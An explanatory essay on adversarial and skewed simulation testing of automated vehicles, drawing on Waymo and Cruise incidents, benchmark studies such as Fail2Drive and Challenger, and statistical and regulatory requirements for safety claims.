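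School buses are another example. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software classified them as impeding it, according to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

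A search for collisions could easily have missed this fault. If no child is on the road, the car passes a stationary bus in another lane without coming close to hitting anything. The search could add a child who steps out, but Waymo reported that the system for detecting and avoiding people still worked, so the car might have braked for the child and passed the test despite the fault.

A simulation that contains only the vehicle's software can't reproduce a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had finished updating its cars in November 2025. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant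 wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

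Much of what went wrong in the Cruise crash of October 2023 happened after the collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.8 seconds later. A twentieth of a second after that, it started to pull over because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. She was still under the car, and it dragged her 20 feet.

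A search that ends each run at the first contact would never simulate the dragging. STRIVE also penalises the other vehicles for hitting one another, and this sequence began with a collision between two other road users. Cruise staff had called the scenario "unrealistic", so a human realism check might have rejected it too.

A check for whether the crash was avoidable could also have discarded this case. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. A driver with the 0.75-second reaction time in Regulation 157 would also have hit her, so a simple filter would discard the crash and everything that followed. Koopman points out that the robotaxi could have slowed down earlier. It had instead accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane.

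Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 30 to 300 million miles without such a collision to support a rate that low by driving alone. Cruise reached its estimate in about three weeks by reviewing past driving and simulating comparable situations. Simulation can therefore help with such failures if the tester knows to continue the run after the impact.

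These documents give examples of harm that a collision search can easily miss. They don't establish how Waymo or Cruise tested their software before release, including whether either company relied on collision searches.

A generator that only changes how other road users move can't create hazards such as a flooded or closed lane. Waymo recalled software in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A month later it reported a fault that could let cars enter motorway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

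Testers can look for these failures in citations, complaints from emergency services and footage from school bus cameras. They should also count how many times each failure could have occurred, because 12 violations in 100 encounters with stopped buses is a much higher rate than 12 in 100,000. Before a release, they can run the old and new software through the same bus encounters and count violations instead of crashes. This comparison would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the 2025 fault, since the behaviour appeared only with the new release.

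To search for more kinds of harm, testers have to define each one and build the situations in which it can occur. They also have to measure the harms together. In both the school-bus and the Cruise case, the dangerous movement came from a feature meant partly to keep the vehicle out of other people's way, so a search that penalised only obstruction would have favoured those features. Testers can combine the harms into one score, which requires deciding how many minutes of ambulance delay are as bad as a collision, or keep separate scores, which requires running more searches.

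### Many copies of one failure

Even with a good definition of harm, a search can spend nearly all its runs on one fault. Suppose a vehicle brakes late for cut-ins from the left. Once a hill-climbing program finds one crash caused by this fault, small changes to the gap or speed will produce many similar ones. A list of 500 crashes may then all come from the same fault.

To measure diversity, testers first need to decide what makes two scenarios different. They can define a distance between scenarios, based for example on speeds and paths, and average it over all pairs. This is simple, but a set that leaves out many kinds of scenario can score higher than one that includes them. Suppose scenarios lie on a line from 0 to 1. A set with half its scenarios at each end and none in the middle has an average distance of about 0.5, while a set spread evenly along the line has an average of only about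 0.33.

Another option is to sort the failures into types, as Rempe and colleagues did by direction and angle of impact, and count how many types appear. Testers can also calculate an effective number of types:

effective number = exp(−Σ sₖ · ln sₖ)

where sₖ is the share of failures that belong to type k. If 490 of the 500 crashes are cut-ins from the left and five other types have two crashes each, the plain count is 6 but the effective number is only 1.14. An engineer looking for faults may care more about the 6, since two examples can be enough to start a repair. The 1.14 mostly describes how the search spent its time.

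A search can reward diversity directly by maximising

danger(x) + β · (distance from x to the nearest failure already found)

If β is too small, the search keeps producing copies of scenarios it has already found, and if β is too large, it collects strange scenarios that aren't dangerous. Another approach divides the scenario space into cells, such as ranges of speed and impact angle, and keeps the most dangerous scenario found in each cell, even if that scenario is mild.

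Adding random noise takes less computation and also spreads out the search. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a generator that turns dangerous manoeuvres into video. The program scores a batch of possible paths for the adversary, then draws a new batch from them in which the best paths can appear several times. It adds noise to every path and uses a diffusion model to turn the results back into plausible driving. This helps the search explore, but each round of planning keeps only the highest-scoring path. Much of the variety in the finished videos probably comes from starting in different scenes and choosing the adversary at random.

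None of these methods can vary a feature that the tester left out. A set can cover every combination of speed, gap and angle without including a single school bus. Crashes that look different can also have the same cause, so a better test of variety is to repair one fault and run all the scenarios again. If 480 of the 500 crashes disappear, those 480 probably had a common cause. The engineers should then repeat the search itself, because new kinds of crash may appear once the kind that was easiest to find is gone.

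Covering many features takes a lot of computing time. Ten features with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations, and at RiskFlow's 49 seconds per scene, one machine would need about 15 years to produce one scenario for each. A diverse set can also be even less representative of traffic than a repetitive one, because it may include rare and common crashes in equal numbers.

### Tests the system has already seen

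Suppose a vehicle has five faults and each causes two crashes per million encounters. If almost all of the 500 crashes came from one fault, repairing it might lower the failure rate on those 500 scenarios from 100% to 4%, but the overall crash rate would fall only from ten per million encounters to eight.

Reusing a fixed library of scenarios can distort the result even if engineers never look at the individual tests. Suppose a team runs 20 versions of a driving system on the same 200 scenarios, and each version would fail 10% of scenarios in the long run. If the versions fail independently of one another, the best will typically fail only about 6% of the 200. The team will choose that version and report its score, although its long-run failure rate is 10%, the same as the others.

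In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue that models in the CARLA simulator often face the same scenarios in testing as in training, so a high score can reflect memorisation. To measure this, they built 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an unfamiliar version of it. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or some of the cones might be missing from roadworks. The unfamiliar versions fall into 17 classes.

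| Driving model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The models' average success rate fell from 63% on familiar routes to 48% on unfamiliar ones. The average drop was 22.8% relative to each model's score on familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 was the best model on familiar routes, but its failure rate rose from 15% to 42% on unfamiliar ones, where TransFuser++ did better.

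PlanT 2.0 scored 100 for driving around roadworks in the CARLA simulator, on a measure that combines success with driving quality. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign, its score dropped to 0. TransFuser++ had the opposite weakness, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. The models seem to have learned which objects signal roadworks in CARLA rather than the more general rule that a car can't drive through things.

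The drop was largest when the new scenario required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting behind vehicles that blocked the whole road. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by an average of 53.6% in these scenarios. It fell by only 7.2% when the reason to slow down or stop looked different but that familiar response was still correct.

The unfamiliar routes might also be harder. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's own information, and its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This is good evidence that the routes are solvable, but weaker evidence that they are equally difficult, because the team had extended that driver to handle the new scenarios.

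Fail2Drive shows that software can score well on familiar tests and still have a weakness that small changes expose. It doesn't directly measure what happens when a company tunes its software on a private library. Its models learned from examples of driving, and all the tests took place in a simulator. The 22.8% figure also doesn't describe an increase in real-world risk, since one of the scenarios is a wall with a picture of a road printed on it.

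A company can check for the same problem by comparing its usual score with the score on new scenarios not used in development. Paired routes make the comparison easier to interpret by ruling out differences in location and traffic. If a system passes 300 new tests, the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 1% on tests of that kind. Once engineers have used those tests to choose or repair a version, they need another set, which makes the check expensive. The old library is still useful for checking that repaired faults haven't returned.

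Fail2Drive will have this problem too. Its rules forbid training on the scenarios, but the scenarios are public, and a developer who repeatedly picks the version of a driving system with the best Fail2Drive score is also tuning to the test.

### When the planner knows where everything is

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of the objects around it from the simulator, so missed detections can't explain its failures. Many tests work this way, including STRIVE's and the 2025 assessment of Autoware. This reduces the resources tests need and helps engineers isolate mistakes in planning, but a vehicle that can't detect cyclists can still pass.

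The crash rate contains both kinds of error:

crash rate = P(seen) · P(crash if seen) + P(missed) · P(crash if missed)

Suppose a system fails to detect another road user in one of every 10,000 encounters and crashes in half of those cases. When it detects everyone, it crashes once in a million encounters. Its true crash rate is then about 51 per million encounters, but a test that gives the system the exact position of every road user would measure only one per million.

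Perception errors played a large part in the Cruise crash. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes how the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian when the other car hit her. One of its cameras later showed her legs beside the vehicle, but the software didn't recognise them, apparently because its training had not included such images. A simulator that supplied her position to the software would not have reproduced this error.

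Challenger gives the driving system camera images instead of positions. It starts with a recorded nuScenes scene and picks a nearby vehicle to be the adversary. The search rewards close encounters and penalises collisions and driving off the road, and a simple model of a car keeps the movement physically possible. The program discards the scene if the adversary hits anything or if the test vehicle's recorded path would no longer be safe. An image generator then produces video for six cameras around the test vehicle.

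Xu and colleagues tested four *end-to-end* models, which plan a path directly from camera images. They used the original videos, the same scenes redrawn by the image generator, and 156 adversarial scenes. The table gives the share of planned paths that hit something, averaged over planning periods of one, two and three seconds.

| Model | Original video | Redrawn video | Adversarial video |
|---|---|---|---|
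| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% |

The redrawn video is the fairest baseline because it contains the same kinds of visual fault as the adversarial video. Collision rates in the adversarial scenes were 7 to 19 times those in the redrawn video. Redrawing alone had a much smaller effect, though it still increased DiffusionDrive's collision rate by about two thirds.

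A smaller experiment on 20 scenes also suggests that the manoeuvres caused most of the increase. UniAD failed in 6.17% of samples with the full search, but in 0.13% when Xu and colleagues removed the step that scores how dangerous each path is.

The models shared some weaknesses. When Xu and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which one model had collided, each of the other models collided in 45% to 85% of them. These figures look high partly because a scenario contains about 39 samples and a single collision counts as a failure. Comparing them with each model's failure rate on unselected scenarios would show how much of the overlap comes from the selection.

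It's harder to tell how many of the collisions were perception failures. In the two examples that Xu and colleagues examine, UniAD wrongly predicted what the other car would do. In one, it predicted that a car on its right would turn right, but the car was overtaking. A planner given perfect position data could make the same mistake. The search is also based only on movement, because producing video for every possible path would have been impractical. It therefore looks for cars that behave dangerously, and only by chance finds things that are difficult to see.

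Challenger also tests the models in *open loop*. Each model plans a path from each piece of video, but its plan doesn't change the video it receives next. If the plan drifts slightly towards another car, the next images still come from the original path, so errors can't build up and the model can't recover from them. The experiments cover only systems that rely on cameras.

To find perception failures, testers can compare a system's detections with the true object positions, which the simulator provides. If the system allows it, they can also run the same scenario twice, once with images and once with the true positions. A crash that happens only with images points to perception. Both methods require access to the system's internal parts, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

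Producing sensor data for every test takes a lot of computing, and the images may introduce faults of their own. A compromise that needs less computing is to keep the simple simulator but hide objects or move them slightly, at the rates at which such errors have been measured in real driving. The errors also have to last as long as real ones do. If a tester hides a pedestrian in a random 1% of frames, at ten frames a second, the pedestrian will almost never disappear for a whole second. The Cruise robotaxi's tracking of the pedestrian, by contrast, became intermittent two seconds before the car hit her and never properly recovered.

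## What a safety claim can say when the tests are skewed

Even with thousands of test results, a developer still has to decide what to claim. The statement "The tests show that the vehicle is safe" can mean at least five different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the tests be skewed? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail | One failing run that others can repeat, in a simulator that is accurate for that situation | Yes |
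| A careful driver would have avoided the crash | The same scenario with a stated reference driver, run from the moment of danger and from the start | Yes |
| The crash rate is below a stated limit | Independent draws from p, or weighted draws from a known q that can reach every kind of failure | Only with weights |
| The tests cover the dangerous scenarios | A definition of what counts as covered, and reasons to think it leaves out nothing important | Yes, if nothing is missing |
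| One system or version is safer than another | Estimates of both crash rates under the same p, with the uncertainty of the difference | Only with weights |

A coverage claim depends on the list of scenarios it is based on. For the staged part of their Autoware assessment, Liu and colleagues chose 14 kinds of scenario that represent 71.5% of crashes in the type of city driving they assessed. Their claim is clear because they state what they counted, and it leaves the other 28.5% of crashes outside the test. Within each kind, they placed more tests where the vehicle would have to brake hardest, ran each test three times, and failed the vehicle if it collided even once. Autoware passed six of the 14 according to the paper's abstract, but eight according to its introduction.

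Comparisons go wrong easily when the search has run against only one of the two systems. Suppose a search finds 500 crashes of version 1, and version 2 crashes in only 100 of the same scenarios. Version 1 failed all 500 because the search selected them for that reason, and a search against version 2 might find 500 crashes that version 1 avoids. It is fairer to draw scenarios from one known q, run both versions in each, and average the weighted differences:

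difference in crash rate = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 if version 1 or version 2 crashes in scenario xᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Scenarios in which both versions crash or both pass add nothing to the sum. This often makes the difference more precise than the two separate crash rates.

### 3,000 tests without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 scenarios independently from q and the vehicle passes them all. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of scenarios drawn from that same q.

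On its own, the result puts no limit on the crash rate in traffic. If the test set again contains no motorcycles, a vehicle that crashes every time it encounters one still passes all 3,000 tests. If one in 100 encounters in traffic involves a motorcycle, that vehicle's crash rate is 1%, ten times the limit from the tests.

The developer needs to know how badly q can under-represent a scenario. If the importance weight p/q is never larger than some number W, then

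crash rate = Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · q(x) · P(failure in x) ≤ W · (test failure rate)

If half the tests come from p, W is at most 2, so 3,000 passes support a claim that the crash rate is at most 0.2% per encounter. With one encounter every five miles, the vehicle could still crash as often as every 2,500 miles. American drivers had one reported crash about every 526,000 miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used.

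A narrower claim can be much stronger. Suppose all 3,000 tests are tight cut-ins, with each kind as common in the tests as it is among tight cut-ins on the road. If the tests limit the crash rate in tight cut-ins to 0.001, and one cut-in in 100,000 is tight, then the vehicle crashes in a tight cut-in at most once per 100 million cut-ins of all kinds (0.00001 × 0.001). This limit doesn't cover crashes in ordinary cut-ins, which may well matter more. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is like that too, so the figure doesn't show that ordinary driving is more dangerous per mile, but a test set made up only of emergencies would miss those crashes.

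Even the 0.1% limit holds only if the scenarios are drawn independently. Most adversarial generators choose each scenario based on earlier results, so the rule of three doesn't apply to 3,000 steps of such a search. A clean result means only that this search found nothing from these starting scenes with this much computing time. Testers could make it more informative by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, they have some reason to trust it to find faults of that kind.

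### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers argued about skewed tests long before automated vehicles. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing a program. In *debug testing*, testers look for inputs they expect to cause failures. In *operational testing*, they draw inputs at random from the distribution the program will meet in use. Testing with adversarial scenarios is a form of debug testing, and testing with scenarios drawn from p is a form of operational testing.

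Earlier studies had mostly asked which method is more likely to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues asked how reliable the program is after the engineers have repaired everything the tests revealed. They avoid the word "fault", because different engineers can cure the same failures with different changes, and refer instead to a *failure region*, the set of inputs that one repair fixes. Suppose a program has one failure region. A use of the program falls into it with probability f, and a debug test does so with probability d. After T tests, the expected chance of failure in use is

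f · (1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing

f · (1 − f)ᵀ with operational testing

Debug testing is therefore better if d is larger than f. If the tests differ in cost, debug testing is better roughly when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is larger than f times the number of operational tests it allows. For the invented vehicle that crashes in two of every million natural cut-ins and in 10% of the skewed tests, d is 50,000 times f, so one skewed test is about as likely to reveal that weakness as 50,000 natural ones.

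With several failure regions, the expected chance of failure is the sum of such terms. Debug testing can find many failures while improving the program very little, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". This happens when tests often trigger failures that almost never occur in use but rarely trigger the common ones. An example would be a team that keeps fixing the faults behind crashes with wrong-way drivers while its vehicle misjudges ordinary merges.

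One of their numerical examples shows how the better testing method can change as testing goes on. A program has one large failure region, which causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and 19 small ones, which each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000. Debug testers divide their tests evenly among 20 groups of inputs, one for each region. A test from the large region's group has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering that region, but a test from a small region's group has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering its region.

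| Tests | Expected chance of failure after debug testing | After operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| About 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

The debug testers soon remove the one large problem they know how to find and then make almost no progress, while operational testing keeps revealing the small ones. The testers can't tell when to switch to operational testing, because the right moment depends on failures they haven't found yet.

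In another example, a program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large region accounts for 1%, and five small ones account for 0.1% each. The team wants to bring the total down to 1% with six tests, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testers with a 50% chance of hitting each small region are 97% likely to find at least one failure, compared with 9% for operational testers. But they have only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for operational testers.

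*Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) extended the comparison to programs of varying quality. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary work by the same pair in which debug testing could do better on average but with more varied results, leaving more programs with an unacceptably high chance of failure.

Crashes of a good automated vehicle are far rarer than any of these failures. Frankl and colleagues also consider extremely rare failures, which operational testing has almost no chance of triggering, so debug testing is the only practical way to make the program more reliable. But debug testing can't show how reliable the program has become, because the failure rate in debug tests has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use. A developer therefore has good reason to spend most of the testing budget on adversarial scenarios,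 but still needs separate evidence for the crash rate.

The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that each repair works, and that no repair causes new failures. The last assumption is doubtful for a driving system built on neural networks, because retraining a network to fix one manoeuvre can change its behaviour in others. The model also treats all failures as equally harmful, although Frankl and colleagues point out that testers could apply it separately to each level of severity.

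### What current rules require

Recent rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer makes the argument and an authority checks it. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). When the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative said they rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after approval than on strict tests with pass marks (session report, GlobalAutoRegs).

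Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the safety case. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) suggests they choose scenarios based on the vehicle's features, the conditions it can operate in, and the scenarios and claims in the safety case. They may use simulation within the simulator's limits. An assessor who chooses only from the developer's scenarios is likely to miss whatever the developer left out, so assessors should also use outside sources such as complaints and crash reports.

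UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets out parallel worldwide provisions that require developers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. The guidance on what evidence will satisfy an assessor was still a draft in summer 2026. A revised version was expected to reach a committee meeting in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

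The European Union's detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force as amended in March 2026. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though makers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to support that limit from driving data alone. At 25 miles per hour, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

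The maker has to meet an overall target and also show that the vehicle adds no risk in any type of safety-relevant scenario. A skewed mix of types doesn't distort the comparisons within each type, because a tester can compare the vehicle with human drivers in cut-ins without knowing how common cut-ins are. That comparison still depends on how tight the cut-ins are. To check the overall target, the tester also has to know how often each type occurs.

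The EU regulation also sets out which cut-ins the vehicle must handle without a collision, and it is stricter than the driver model in UN Regulation 157. It assumes that a fully automated vehicle starts braking after 0.1 seconds and reaches a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared 0.3 seconds later. If another car cuts in while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above about 0.67 seconds, a gap of 3.3 metres. This applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and the limit is more lenient if passengers are standing or unbelted. The driver model in Regulation 157 needs a gap of about 7 metres, so a filter based on it would excuse a crash in a 5-metre cut-in that the EU regulation requires the vehicle to avoid.

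Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness physical tests, and the maker has to show that the simulator's results agree with them. For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also requires the vehicle to avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, which is easier to demand at no more than 30 km/h. The amendment adds a list of test scenarios, lets the authority set the pass marks, and prepares for approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. The earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

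GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves some or all of the time, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires makers to run simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* gives its publication date as 30 July 2026 and describes it as a legally binding minimum for market access. TechNode reports that it also covers remote assistance, the part of the system that failed when a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin.

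The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first one, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog. The piece argues that manufacturers should have to demonstrate what a vehicle does when an ambulance needs to get through a junction or a police officer overrules the traffic lights.

Developers also use several standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor misses a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues describe ISO 34502 as a framework for scenario tests of such hazards and UL 4600 as a method for assessing the whole safety case. Under ISO 34502, a vehicle only has to handle critical situations that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Both conditions must be quantified before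 anyone can apply them, "foreseeable" with a minimum frequency under p and "preventable" with a reference driver.

None of the requirements described here obliges a developer to publish q or to weight the results by p. The EU regulation comes closest, requiring makers to document how they generated any scenarios beyond the prescribed ones and to support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving or crash data. The application form has entries for how they selected the scenarios and how uncertain the results are. An authority could ask for q and the weights under those entries, but a maker could also fill them in with a description of the search and a list of passes. An overall comparison with human drivers depends on how often scenarios occur, so a maker who bases it on a skewed set has to weight the results somehow, whether or not the form requires it.

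The criteria for assessing scenarios in ISO 34505, another voluntary standard, include frequency, criticality and complexity, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. Recording each scenario's frequency would give testers much of what they need to estimate p.

### Simulated miles as proof

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and 2007 Turing Award winner, thinks developers still have no scientific way to prove a robotaxi safe. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he dismissed an American company's claim to have simulated 10 to 11 billion miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He wants developers to link simulated miles to real ones and to state the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration. He thinks a more basic problem is that they have no coverage criterion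 to establish that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. Engineers have such criteria for ordinary software, he argues, but not for automated vehicles.

He is right to demand a link to real miles. By the rule of three, 10 billion crash-free simulated miles would support a claim of at most 0.03 crashes per 100 million miles, if the simulated traffic matched real traffic. At the rate Waymo reports on real roads, a fleet would have about 6,700 injury crashes in 10 billion miles. A simulation with none must either leave out much of what happens on the road or count crashes very differently.

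The demand for a coverage criterion is more debatable. If the scenarios are independent draws from an accurate p and the simulator is accurate, nobody has to list the dangerous situations beforehand. Each kind turns up about as often as it does on the road, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the total risk from the kinds that haven't turned up. Coverage criteria are also weaker than Sifakis suggests, even for ordinary software. A common one requires the tests to execute every line of the program, but a line can work for one input and fail for another. Frankl and colleagues described the evidence linking such coverage to software quality as preliminary at best, although that was in 1998.

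Sifakis's objection is much stronger for adversarial tests. They aren't drawn from p, so the statistical argument needs weights, and a developer who reports only that the search found nothing is relying on coverage, even without saying so. Sifakis estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can check each one separately, but they also have to check the combinations, which is harder because there are 105 pairs and 759,375 sequences of five, even with speed and traffic held fixed.

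Developers answer part of the objection by combining simulation with road records, as Cruise did for its recall estimate. CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, plans to compare simulated and physical tests of how its robotaxis stop to pick up and drop off passengers, using 11 years of data from its own service. Sifakis praises this approach of proving one part of the job at a time. But he is the chief scientific adviser to CaoCao's AI centre and directs his criticism at American companies, so his praise should carry less weight than his technical argument.

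### Checking the estimate against road crashes

A simulated crash rate is a prediction that a developer can test once vehicles are on the road. Suppose the simulated rate is one crash per million miles. If that rate is correct, the developer should expect ten crashes in ten million miles, and there is only about a 5% chance of 16 or more, so a count that high is a good reason to doubt the estimate. If the true rate is double the prediction, the chance of 16 or more crashes is 84%.

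About ten predicted crashes are therefore enough to detect most twofold underestimates. Ten injury crashes at Waymo's rate would take about 15 million miles of driving, and ten deaths at the American human rate would take more than 900 million. A developer will therefore usually have to check the simulation on minor crashes and hope that it is as accurate for fatal ones. After one million miles, the developer in the example would expect one crash but would see none 37% of the time, so an early record without crashes is weak evidence.

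The total number of crashes in a simulation can also match the real total by accident. If the simulation produces twice as many junction crashes as happen on the road and half as many rear-end crashes, the errors may cancel out until the fleet moves to a city with more junctions. Developers should therefore compare simulated and real crashes separately for each type.

A developer can use road data to check p, the assumed scenario frequencies, much sooner than the crash rate, because close encounters are more common than crashes. Suppose the developer assumed that a vehicle meets one cut-in every five miles and that one cut-in in 100,000 is tight. Ten million miles should then include about 20 tight cut-ins. If the vehicles record 40, p is probably wrong, even if none of the 40 led to a crash. The developer can also rebuild those 40 encounters in the simulator and check whether the simulated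 vehicle brakes as early and as hard as the real one did. Together, these checks can show whether a wrong estimate comes from the frequencies or from the simulator.

The comparison has to use the same software, the same kind of road and the same definition of a crash. The EU regulation makes it easier to match the software because it requires vehicles to record which version was running at each collision they detect. If a manufacturer departs from the prescribed scenario parameters, the European Commission also requires monitoring data from vehicles in service to support the assumptions behind the new parameters.

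*Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, treats using road experience to update developers' test scenarios as a central part of its method. These updates improve the next test set, but the developer then needs data from later miles or another city to check the revised simulation.

Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, says in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that "the true test of these systems will come from operational experience". It is reasonable to call operational experience the best evidence, but members of the public bear the risk while it accumulates. A developer can limit that risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding only while crash counts remain consistent with the prediction. Developers also have to keep a separate count of harm that occurs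 without a collision, such as a delayed ambulance.

### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a skewed test only if they know how the tester skewed it. The table gives these details for an invented test of cut-ins, where the vehicle crashes in a fifth of the tight cut-ins.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Generator's objective | Short time to collision after a cut-in, whoever is at fault |
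| Test distribution q | 10,000 independent draws, half from p and half from tight cut-ins only |
| Source of p | Lane changes recorded in one city in 2025, of which one in 100,000 was tight |
| Filters | Physical limits ruled out 1,500 draws, all from the tight half; no filter for unusual driving |
| Avoidability | Of 700 crashes, a stated reference driver would have avoided 580 |
| Weights | 2 for an ordinary cut-in, 0.0000286 for a tight one, zero for an impossible one |
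| Estimated crash rate | 2.0 per million cut-ins, of which 1.7 were avoidable |

The number of scenarios that each filter removed affects the estimate. The 1,500 impossible cut-ins have a weight of zero because they never happen on the road, but they were still among the 10,000 draws. If the tester divides the weighted crashes by the remaining 8,500, the estimate rises to about 2.4 per million, which is 18% too high. A filter that removes possible but unusual scenarios makes the estimate too low, because it deletes crashes that could happen on the road. For the same reason, the report gives the crash rate both with and without the unavoidable crashes, since those can also hurt passengers.

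A reader can also use the weights to check how fragile the estimate is. All 700 crashes were in tight cut-ins, so each contributes the same tiny amount. A single crash in an ordinary cut-in, with a weight of 2, would have added 200 per million to the estimate of 2.0. None of the 5,000 draws from p ended in a crash, which by itself supports only an upper limit of 600 per million. The report should give that limit next to the estimate, because the limit doesn't depend on the tester having looked for danger in the right place.

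If the search didn't draw from a known distribution, the tester should list q as "unknown". The tester then has no weights to report and should not give a crash rate. The failures are still worth publishing, along with the number of runs, the starting scenes and the rule for stopping.

If a tester also publishes the individual scenarios and their outcomes, others can use their own p. If tight cut-ins are three times as common in another city, engineers there can triple the weights and get an estimate of six crashes per million from the same runs. If that city also has snow, they will need new tests, because none of the 10,000 draws included snow.
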